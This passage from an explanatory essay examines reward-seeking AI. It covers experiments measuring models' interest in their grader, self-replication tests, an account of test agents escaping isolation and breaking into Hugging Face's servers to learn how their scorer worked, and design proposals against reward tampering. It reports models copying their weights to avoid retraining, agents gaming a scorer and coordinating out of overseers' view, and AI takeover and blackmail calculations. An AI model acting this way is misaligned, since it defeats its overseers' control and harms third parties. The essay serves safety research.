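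Such reasoning about the grader is suggestive, because Turner said in a 2025 note that training might strengthen it. But it is a poor measure by itself, because a model may think about the grader and then ignore it, or may have learned to please the grader without ever mentioning it.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studies models that were first trained to have a particular character and then rewarded for misbehaving. In one test, the user claims to be one of the model's graders. Another AI reads the model's private reasoning and records whether the model mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer, and whether it suspects a test. Any attentive reader of the request would mention the grader, so a mention alone doesn't suggest that the model wants a good score. A model that gives the grader as a reason to answer might want one, though its stated reason may not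 be why it answered.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct approach, developed by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The researchers give a model contrasting beliefs about what its grader rewards and measure how far its behaviour follows. For example, they might convince one copy of a model that its grader rewards long answers and another copy that it rewards short ones. The copies should write much the same answer if they care only about helping the user, but different answers if they want a high score.

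This is similar to telling the self-grading models that low grades now earn more reward. A habit learned in training shouldn't reverse because of a new belief about the grader, so a model that reverses its behaviour must be using that belief.

Apollo Research reports that an open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted its behaviour in the grader's favour by 33 per cent on average. A version the researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards shifted by 86 per cent. Apollo Research concludes that reinforcement learning can make a model increasingly reward-seeking, and that such a model may act against its developers' intentions if it believes this will earn more reward.

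Of the experiments described here, this one gives the best evidence that training can produce something like wanting reward. It also fits the earlier example of two competing motives, where tasks with loopholes strengthened the desire for reward and honest tasks did not change it. But the higher figure comes from a model trained to cheat, so it shows what such training can do, not how common the result is. The lower figure is harder to interpret because a model that wanted to please its developers might also follow the grader's preferences, taking them as a clue to what the developers wanted.

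A reward-seeker also needn't value reward for its own sake. It may want a high score so that training leaves its other goals alone, or so that it has more influence later, and the researchers' definition covers these cases. This possibility is plausible. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that another model, GLM-5.3, sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its future behaviour.

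During training, a model that wants reward and one that seeks it only to protect another goal could behave identically. They would probably behave differently after training, when no grader is scoring their answers. The model with another goal could start pursuing it and would no longer need the grader. The model that wants reward would have to restart a grader or build one before it had any reward to protect or copy.

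## Has an AI system spread to other machines for the sake of a score?

No AI system is known to have spread to other machines for the sake of a score. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, apparently to learn how the test would score them, but nobody has reported that they copied themselves there. Other AI models have copied themselves from machine to machine, but they did it because researchers told them to.

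### Can AI systems copy themselves?

To copy itself, a language model has to obtain its own weights, find a powerful enough computer, install itself there and keep running. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these skills separately with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company.

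According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were better at getting money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running.

AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tasks are simplified, and to spread, a model would have to complete every stage in a row without anyone noticing. With a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages, it would get through all four only 13 per cent of the time. RepliBench is therefore more useful for ruling out the ability to replicate than for confirming it. A model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't replicate, but AISI doesn't claim that a model that can do them all could replicate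 from start to finish.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence by telling models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working AI model on it. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
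| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Refusals make a large difference to some models' success rates. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in only 15 per cent overall.

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download, instead of copying themselves. Qwen models did copy themselves, and one fairly small version succeeded in 16 of 48 runs. In a separate demonstration, the same version started from a single instruction on a machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. Each copy set up the next until the researchers stopped the experiment.

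A program spreads widely only if each copy makes more than one further copy, on average, before someone removes it. In a version of the experiment where each copy had to launch the next attack itself, a larger Qwen model succeeded in 2 of 32 runs. At that rate, a copy would need an average of 16 attempts to produce one successor. If each attempt took an hour, that would take 16 hours, much less than the median of 10 days that Air and colleagues cite for organisations to detect an intrusion.

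Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The servers in the experiment each had one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the models where to find them. A real target would need expensive graphics processors, which few servers on the internet have. A wirehead built from one of these models couldn't run a full copy of itself on every computer, even if it could break into them all.

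### Do they try it unprompted?

In December 2025, AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. In some experiments, however, models have tried to copy themselves without being told to. Air and colleagues cite one in which more than half the models did so when the service they were running came under strain. In another, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to a different server after learning that they would be replaced. In a third, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control.

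*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test that also puts an agent under strain. The agent manages a service on a group of computers, and its instructions say nothing about replication. The researchers watch whether heavy demand or a shortage of resources leads it to copy itself. But running more copies of a program is an ordinary way to cope with heavy demand, so an agent that copied itself might just be doing its job.

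None of these experiments involved a model copying itself for the sake of a score. The models that faced replacement or retraining had a reason to want a backup, as a wirehead might, but they seem to have been protecting their existing goals or continued operation.

### What happened at Hugging Face?

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it were taking ExploitGym, which tests how well AI can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

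The fullest account of the agents' reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had an impossible task. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. While looking for a way round this, some agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server. About 1,200 agents used this message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

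Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would check a record of their actions and fail them if they hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent days looking for ways to get around this. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, largely to look for clues to how the scorer worked.

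OpenAI wasn't running that check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and passed.

According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack ended on 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

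### Were the agents after the score?

Early reports gave a simpler motive. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's technical report also describes agents searching for solutions, and calls their actions a byproduct of trying to solve the evaluation.

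METR's analysis in August emphasised the scorer more. It covered the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Of these, 97 cited getting information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30 per cent. The two motives overlap because an agent might want old records to learn about the scorer.

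These figures are rough. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the agents' reasons and had no time to inspect the results in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had given a misleading picture.

The agents' actions are stronger evidence. They could have stopped on the first night if they had only wanted to retrieve the flag, and they wouldn't have tried to fake a legitimate solution if they had wanted to follow their instructions. Their belief that the scorer would reject the flag explains why they kept going. This is a little like the experiments that give models different beliefs about what their grader rewards, but there was no comparison group of agents that thought the flag was enough.

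### How closely does this match the scenario?

| Part of the scenario | In the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Interest in the scorer | Present |
| Reach into other machines | Present |
| Copying the agent's own code | Not reported |
| Defence of a captured reward | Absent |
| Pleasure | Unknown |

The agents were taking a test, so their scores may never have served as a reward signal for training, and an interest in the scorer isn't quite the same as an interest in reward. But they did try to interfere with the scoring instead of earning a pass, as a wirehead would.

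The agents used other machines to search for information and to launch further attacks. METR describes them putting messages, scripts and files on those machines, but not their own weights. They also had little need for more copies, since OpenAI had already launched tens of thousands of agents.

The agents found a way to continue their work without copying themselves. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer called the first agent "my predecessor" and later coordinated hundreds of other agents. An agent that cares about a project can therefore get much of the benefit of a backup by giving its notes to a capable successor.

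No agent is known to have captured the scorer by 13 July, when METR's period of investigation ended. Even a successful agent would have had little to protect, because it would receive one score when it submitted its work and then stop running. The argument that a wirehead builds defences assumes that it expects reward at many later steps. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents just noted that their credentials had stopped working and waited.

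Some agents risked their own scores to help others by volunteering for experiments that could end their runs, so that the rest could learn how the scorer worked. Many of them thought they had already failed, because the scorer would detect that they had obtained the flag improperly. One reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". Another agent, which still expected to pass, decided that a similar experiment was too risky and called it off.

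An agent that added up the scores of all its copies would also make such sacrifices, and that type of reward-maximiser has the most reason to spread. But a simpler explanation is the agents' training, which one researcher told METR had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases.

One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board. Language models learn to write like this from people, so the remark is weak evidence about whether the agent felt anything. The excited remarks METR quotes were also about discoveries, not scores. Even if the agents did enjoy something, there is no sign that they attacked Hugging Face to get more of that enjoyment.

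### What else could explain it?

The agents may have learned to keep trying when a task was blocked, whether or not a score was at stake. OpenAI describes two earlier incidents from May. In one, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files that it couldn't reach, so it tried to get around the block. In the other, an agent needed a protein database for its work and left a note asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI doesn't describe either agent as interested in the scorer.

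The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was trained during the period when agents had an unintended message board and internet access. If getting around obstacles in this way earned reward, training would have strengthened the habit, much as Turner's account of reward predicts. In ExploitGym, the obstacle happened to be a scorer. OpenAI draws lessons about both reward hacking and persistence from the incident, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

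The agents also influenced one another. More than 90 per cent of those already active on the board joined the attack, and a quarter of METR's sample did so at least partly because another agent had assigned them work. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One judged it malicious and stayed out, while another carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. An agent that joins only because its peers have joined may not care much about its own score.

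A further experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could give new agents the same impossible tasks, telling some that the scorer checks only the flag and others that nobody will score their work. Agents pursuing a high score should submit the flag and stop in the first case, and stop trying in the second. Agents that persist out of habit should keep looking for a solution even when nobody is scoring. METR couldn't have tried this on the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, but GPT-5.6 Sol is still in public use.

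## Can the incentive be designed away?

OpenAI meant to keep the agents that attacked Hugging Face off the internet, but the agents found a way out. Developers could lock up or encrypt a reward function, but in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences. They would rather build an agent that gains nothing by doing so.

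A wirehead can have motives to tamper with its reward, protect it afterwards and copy itself. Most proposals remove only one or two of these motives.

### Scoring the future with today's reward function

The kitchen robot had a reason to rewrite its reward function because it judged the future by the points it would receive, and a new function could give it more. Under *current-reward-function optimisation*, the robot instead judges every possible future by the function it has now. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2007 for programs that could rewrite any part of themselves.

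Suppose the function gives one point for each patch of dirt removed. The robot can remove one patch per step and looks ten steps ahead. It could instead use the first step to rewrite the function to give a million points at every later step, after which the robot would have no reason to clean.

| How the robot scores its plans | Clean for ten steps | Rewrite the function first |
|---|---|---|
| By the points it will receive | 10 | 9,000,000 |
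| By today's function, foreseeing that it will stop cleaning | 10 | 0 |
| By today's function, assuming that it will carry on cleaning | 10 | 9 |

Both robots that use today's function prefer to clean, but they react differently to an owner who wants to change that function. Suppose he is about to reward clean windows instead of clean floors, and the robot could spend one step dodging him. The robot that foresees that its behaviour will change expects to remove nine patches if it dodges and none if it doesn't, so it dodges. The other robot assumes it will go on cleaning floors whatever he does, so it doesn't waste a step dodging.

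Everitt and colleagues find the same split in their grid of rocks and diamonds, where the reward function starts out wrong. The agent that foresees changes to itself avoids the user who would correct it, and it collects rocks. The other agent neither avoids the user nor steps on the squares that alter the function, and it collects diamonds as intended. This agent lets people correct it because of its false assumption about its own future, but it also won't protect its reward function from accidents.

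Everitt, Kumar and Hutter also ran an experiment in a puzzle grid where the agent could change the rules, including what earned reward, by pushing words around. The user wanted diamonds, but the grid had more rocks. An ordinary agent soon learned to switch the reward to rocks, while an agent using its current reward function left the words alone. The ordinary agent collected more reward, but the other was much better at collecting diamonds.

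The theory assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If people or other machines could read the function, the agent might want to change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

Current-reward-function optimisation also doesn't stop the robot from tampering with its dirt sensor. If today's function takes the sensor's reading as its input, covering the sensor still scores just as well. The robot would then leave its program alone but cover the sensor, and it would have the same reasons as before to guard the cover and back itself up.

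### Valuing the kitchen instead of the sensor

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and uses a utility function that scores the state of the model instead of the latest sensor reading. If a cleaning robot covers its dirt sensor, the reading falls to zero, but its model still contains a dirty floor and the cover it put on the sensor, so it gains nothing. The model has to account for the robot's actions as well as its observations, because a covered sensor and a clean floor can produce the same reading.

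The designers must write the utility function before they know what the agent's learned model will look like. Hibbard accepts that their description of dirt might match nothing in the model, in which case the agent either fails or keeps looking for a match. Errors in the model also become errors in the utility function. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he replies that such errors can cause serious failures less subtle than wireheading, and that the agent should improve its model and utility function as it learns more. This is a fair answer for large errors, but small ones are more worrying because an agent searching for the highest-scoring kitchen may find one that its model overrates.

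Improving the model also creates something new to tamper with. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that is 90 per cent confident that the world is in one state rather than another. Its model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model might store it as (0.1, 0.9). If the utility function treats the first number as the chance that the floor is clean, changing the model reverses what the agent wants. An agent that foresaw this might try to stop anyone from retraining its model.

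Everitt and colleagues again have the agent plan with the current version and ignore how later changes would affect its behaviour. They combine this with the correctable form of current-reward-function optimisation. Under their assumptions, the resulting agent has no reason to tamper with its reward function, the inputs to that function or its model of the world.

An agent with one of these designs can still have reasons to protect and copy itself, since a robot that wants clean floors can't clean them once someone has unplugged it. The designs also wouldn't restrain an impersonal bliss-maximiser. That agent already cares about the world and not about a reading, so spreading bliss to every computer isn't tampering. The designs would only make its pursuit of bliss more reliable.

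### Treating reward as evidence

It is much easier to reward the robot when the kitchen looks good than to write down what it should value there. Everitt and Hutter's *value reinforcement learning* keeps the reward but changes how the agent uses it. The agent assigns probabilities to several possible utility functions and treats reward as evidence about which one is true.

This isn't enough by itself. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further restriction, the agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does. In one of their chess examples, the agent can lose or aim for a neutral position, which it knows is worth 0. It believes losing has a two-thirds chance of being worth −1 and a one-third chance of being worth 1. The agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1. It expects a value of 1 from this plan because the report will make it certain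 that losing was good, even though it now believes losing is probably bad.

The restriction allows the agent to take an action only if two predictions agree. The first is the reward the agent expects to observe, given everything it knows, including what it has done to its sensor. The second is the reward it *ought* to observe, based only on its possible utility functions.

If the agent loses with its sensor fixed, it is certain to observe a reward of 1. Its utility functions give that reward only a one-in-three chance after a loss, so the rule forbids the plan. With an honest sensor, the expected value of losing is

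⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓

The agent therefore aims for the neutral position, where it can still learn from reward but can no longer decide in advance what it will learn.

Everitt and Hutter tested this in a simulation with 20 states, some of which distorted the reward. The ordinary agent always chose a state where the observed reward was 3, the maximum, whatever the true reward was. Under most settings, the restricted agent had only undistorted states to choose from.

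The rule allows some tampering. In the neutral position, a sensor stuck at 0 would be allowed, because both possible utility functions predict a reward of 0 there. Everitt and Hutter answer that the agent gains nothing by breaking its sensor this way, and that tampering usually takes deliberate effort.

A utility function that endorses tampering is harder to deal with. If the robot thinks its owner might just want the sensor to read zero, covering the sensor could count as giving him what he wants. Cohen's agent faced a similar choice between the number on the magic box and the number the camera records. Everitt and Hutter leave open which utility functions the agent should consider. Their proof also covers only one action followed by one reward, and they deal with agents that rewrite their own programs in a separate paper.

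An agent that tries to learn what people want may also go too far in gathering evidence. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcibly interrogate its user. This would make the user's feedback more informative, which is a legitimate aim under that design.

All these designs assume that developers can choose what the agent maximises. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes remarks that people now rarely talk about "giving" an AI a final goal, because training may produce a different one. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter think developers could fairly easily convert most learning methods that plan with a model. They expect model-free methods, which include the policy-gradient training that Turner wrote about, to be harder to convert.

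### An agent in a sealed room

Designers could instead build a *myopic* agent, which still maximises reward, but only over a short period. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, describes such an agent, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence).

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any steps left in it earn nothing. BoMAI optimises only the total reward for the current episode.

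Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and BoMAI is earning 0.6 per step. After 40 steps, it could persuade the operator to carry a copy of its program to another computer. But the operator would have to open the door, which would end the episode, and BoMAI would lose the 36 points it could have earned in the remaining 60 steps. Anything the copy achieved outside would come too late to add to that episode's reward. BoMAI therefore has no motive to spread or to build defences outside the room. It might still try to control its reward inside the room, perhaps by talking the operator into typing 1 every time.

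Cohen and his co-authors found a possible flaw in this reasoning. The computer stores each reward in memory, and BoMAI might suppose that its reward is the stored number rather than the number the operator typed. It could then trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the stored number. As with the magic box and the camera, its past experience may fit both suppositions.

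BoMAI deals with this by giving less starting weight to explanations that need a lot of memory to simulate events *during* an episode. To work out how its actions might affect its reward through the outside world, BoMAI would have to simulate that world as well as the room, which takes more memory. Each extra unit of memory multiplies an explanation's starting weight by some number β below 1. If β is one half, an explanation that needs ten extra units starts with about a thousandth of the weight.

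The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate explanation of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. As a first test, Cohen and his co-authors looked at programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks and found that memory use rose with the size of the environment. This is rather indirect evidence for a claim about every accurate model of a room and the world outside it.

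Even with that assumption, they prove only that if β is small enough, BoMAI will probably lose interest in the outside world *eventually*. Their argument about the period before then is informal. They expect BoMAI to learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans.

BoMAI might also blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside. Cohen and his co-authors reply that it could only act outside through him, so he could prevent the damage by doing nothing when he left. That works if he recognises the threat, but he might also carry out a harmful plan that he found convincing. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are right. Cohen and his co-authors think people could safely correct this by trial and error, for example by asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument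 against its earlier answer.

A short horizon wouldn't be enough without the sealed room. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected only one score, but they could reach other computers before receiving it. Sealing the room prevents this, but it also rules out most uses of an agent that can work online. BoMAI also needs far more computation than any real computer can provide, and Cohen and his co-authors present it as a theory that practical designs might later draw on.

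### Picking a good plan at random

A maximiser will choose a plan that involves tampering if that plan scores highest, even if only one plan in a million involves it. *Quantilisation* makes the agent less thorough. The designer starts with a collection of ordinary plans, such as those a human cleaner might follow. The agent ranks them by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formal definition, in which the cut-off is the lowest score that no more than a fraction *q* of the plans exceed.

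Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans, and the only one that involves tampering, covering the sensor, has the highest score. A maximiser is certain to choose it. An agent that picks at random from the top 10 per cent chooses among 1,000 plans, so it has a one in a thousand chance of covering the sensor. If it picks from the top 1 per cent, the chance is one in a hundred. In general, a quantiliser that picks from the top fraction *q* can make a plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the original collection. A smaller *q* gives better cleaning but less protection against tampering.

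Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The designer doesn't have to find the rotten apple, or even be sure that any particular apple is good. This is an advantage over a list of forbidden actions, which a clever agent could get around by doing something nobody thought to list.

But the robot has to choose repeatedly. If each choice carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of tampering, the robot has a 63 per cent chance of tampering at least once in 1,000 choices. Even after tampering, it would be unlikely to build a fortress around its sensor, because few cleaners' plans involve one. A quantiliser that imitated programmers might be less safe. Programmers routinely make backups, run software on many machines and write programs that search for the best answer, so its plans could include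 copying itself or building a maximiser.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers agents of this kind whose observed reward may be wrong, and leaves open how they could adjust their own threshold as they learn. A badly set threshold could lead to tampering. If honest cleaning never earns a reward above 0.8, an agent that accepts only plans worth at least 0.9 can only choose to tamper.

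### Putting a ceiling on reward

A simpler change is to cap the reward at 1. The agent then has no reason to use other computers to store the digits of a larger number, or to risk everything for one more bit of memory.

An agent with a ceiling on its reward still has a reason to make that reward more certain. The ceiling does not limit the chance of getting the reward, so the agent can always gain a little from more protection, as the earlier calculation of the value of security showed.

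Designers could also make the agent treat every chance of success above 99 per cent as equally good. An agent already above that threshold would be indifferent to building more defences, but it might still build them.

A ceiling also does little to stop copying if the agent adds up the rewards of its copies. The ceiling would have to apply to the total to remove that motive. An impersonal bliss-maximiser would likewise need a limit on all the bliss in the world, since a limit per mind would lead it to make more minds.

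A low cap on reward also doesn't guarantee that an agent will do its task. Metoyer's agents could give themselves only a limited amount of relief, and most of them still failed to learn the task.

The ceiling does make risky plans unattractive to an agent that is already doing well. People could therefore try to offer it a future so secure that rebelling would be riskier.

### Paying in secret numbers

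Bostrom describes an offer of this kind in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Byrnes quotes in *Reward button alignment*. The AI's final goal is to receive *cryptographic reward tokens*, which are secret strings of numbers that the designers generate before they create the AI. The designers store the tokens securely, hand them out at a steady rate while the AI cooperates, and destroy them if it tries to seize them. The AI can't wirehead by writing arbitrary numbers into its memory, because only the secret numbers count.

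Bostrom also caps the AI's utility and makes each token worth far less than the one before. The first token gives the AI 99 per cent of its maximum possible utility. The second gives it 99 per cent of what remains, for a total of 99.99 per cent, and so on. For this to work, rebelling must always carry at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next token, and cooperating must carry less than a 1 per cent risk.

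To see why these figures work, count the utility the AI has yet to receive as 1, and suppose that an AI which loses its next token gets no more of them. If it cooperates, the next token alone gives it an expected utility of more than

0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801

If the AI rebels, it can expect at most 0.98, even if success would bring it every remaining token. It should therefore cooperate, though the guaranteed margin is only 0.0001.

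The scheme works mainly because each token is worth far less than the one before. Suppose instead there were 100 tokens, each worth 1 per cent of the total, and that cooperating carried a 1 per cent risk, before each token arrived, of losing all those that remained. The AI would expect only about 63 per cent of the maximum from cooperating. A rebellion that had a 2 per cent chance of failure and secured all the tokens if it succeeded would be worth 98 per cent, so the AI would do better to rebel. With Bostrom's figures, the AI has so little to gain after the next token that it would act much like a short-sighted agent.

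Bostrom mainly worries that the AI won't trust the operator to deliver its reward tokens. The operator might change his mind, demand more, overlook good work or fall ill. If the AI put the combined risk of these at 5 per cent and the risk of a rebellion failing at 2 per cent, it would do better to rebel. Keeping every promise would help to build trust, but it wouldn't rule out an accident. The scheme also relies on people being able to tell whether the AI's work is in their interest, because the AI would still get its tokens for harmful work that looked good.

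Byrnes thinks developers could get a similar effect by training an AI to want the tokens, even if they can't write a goal into it directly. He suggests that several people could hold parts of the secret, so that a certain number of them would have to agree to a payment. But he thinks even this is only slightly better than a reward button on a wall. A capable enough AI could try to influence the people who hold the tokens instead of guessing the numbers.

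### Giving the AI what it already wants

Bostrom considers designers who choose what the AI will want. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* starts instead with an AI that has already picked up an unintended desire in training, such as a desire for high scores. It compares satisfying that desire to feeding people so they don't have to steal.

Giving an AI a high score can require very little from developers. If the AI wants them to compute a training update with a reward of 1, but doesn't care what happens to the updated model, they can compute the update and never use the resulting model.

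To find out how much to offer, they run an experiment on tasks like the ones the AI will do in practice:

1. They choose a neutral outcome that the AI will get if they catch it misbehaving, such as an average reward.
2. They offer it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. If it takes the gamble and loses, it gets the neutral outcome.
3. They adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two.

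The developers then make that payment whenever the AI appears to cooperate, with an optional bonus for good work. An AI that wants only cheap things should attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is higher than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will pay. That threshold is about 89 per cent for an AI that is 90 per cent confident of payment, and about 50 per cent for one that is 50 per cent confident.

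The essay lists three ways this could fail. The AI might not believe that the developers will give it what they promised. It might be very confident, perhaps wrongly, that it can take over. Or it might have other unintended desires that are hard to satisfy, in which case satisfying the easy ones could make matters worse. If 90 per cent of its motivation came from easily satisfied desires and 10 per cent from a desire for power, satisfying the easy ones would leave the desire for power as its main motivation. The fear of losing what the developers provide would still restrain it to some extent.

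To address the first failure, the author suggests that developers build trust by honouring every offer, including those made in experiments. The author concedes that the second applies to an AI vastly more powerful than humanity, and recommends the method mainly for earlier systems that couldn't yet take over. Developers can look for hidden ambitions with their existing safety tests, but they would need to be fairly sure that nearly all of an AI's unintended desires took little to satisfy.

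Finding out what an AI wants may be the biggest obstacle. When the author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, and in the other it wouldn't choose. A summary of its reasoning included the remark that it was "not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up". It may have been telling the truth, or it may have thought its developers would disapprove of such a desire.

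A satisfied AI might also stop trying. An AI that pursues high scores may keep working after its program has failed the tests ten times, whereas one already promised nearly full reward might give up. The author thinks a little more training could fix this but might make the AI harder to satisfy. On work that people can't easily check, however, satisfying the AI might improve the results, because an AI with a guaranteed score has less reason to make bad research look good.

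The bargain suits an AI that only wants a high score on each task. A patient reward-maximiser is harder to satisfy because it also wants its future rewards to be safe. An agent that adds up the rewards of its copies would want reward for every copy it could make. An agent that wants as much bliss as possible, no matter who feels it, would want to use the computers its developers kept for themselves to produce more.
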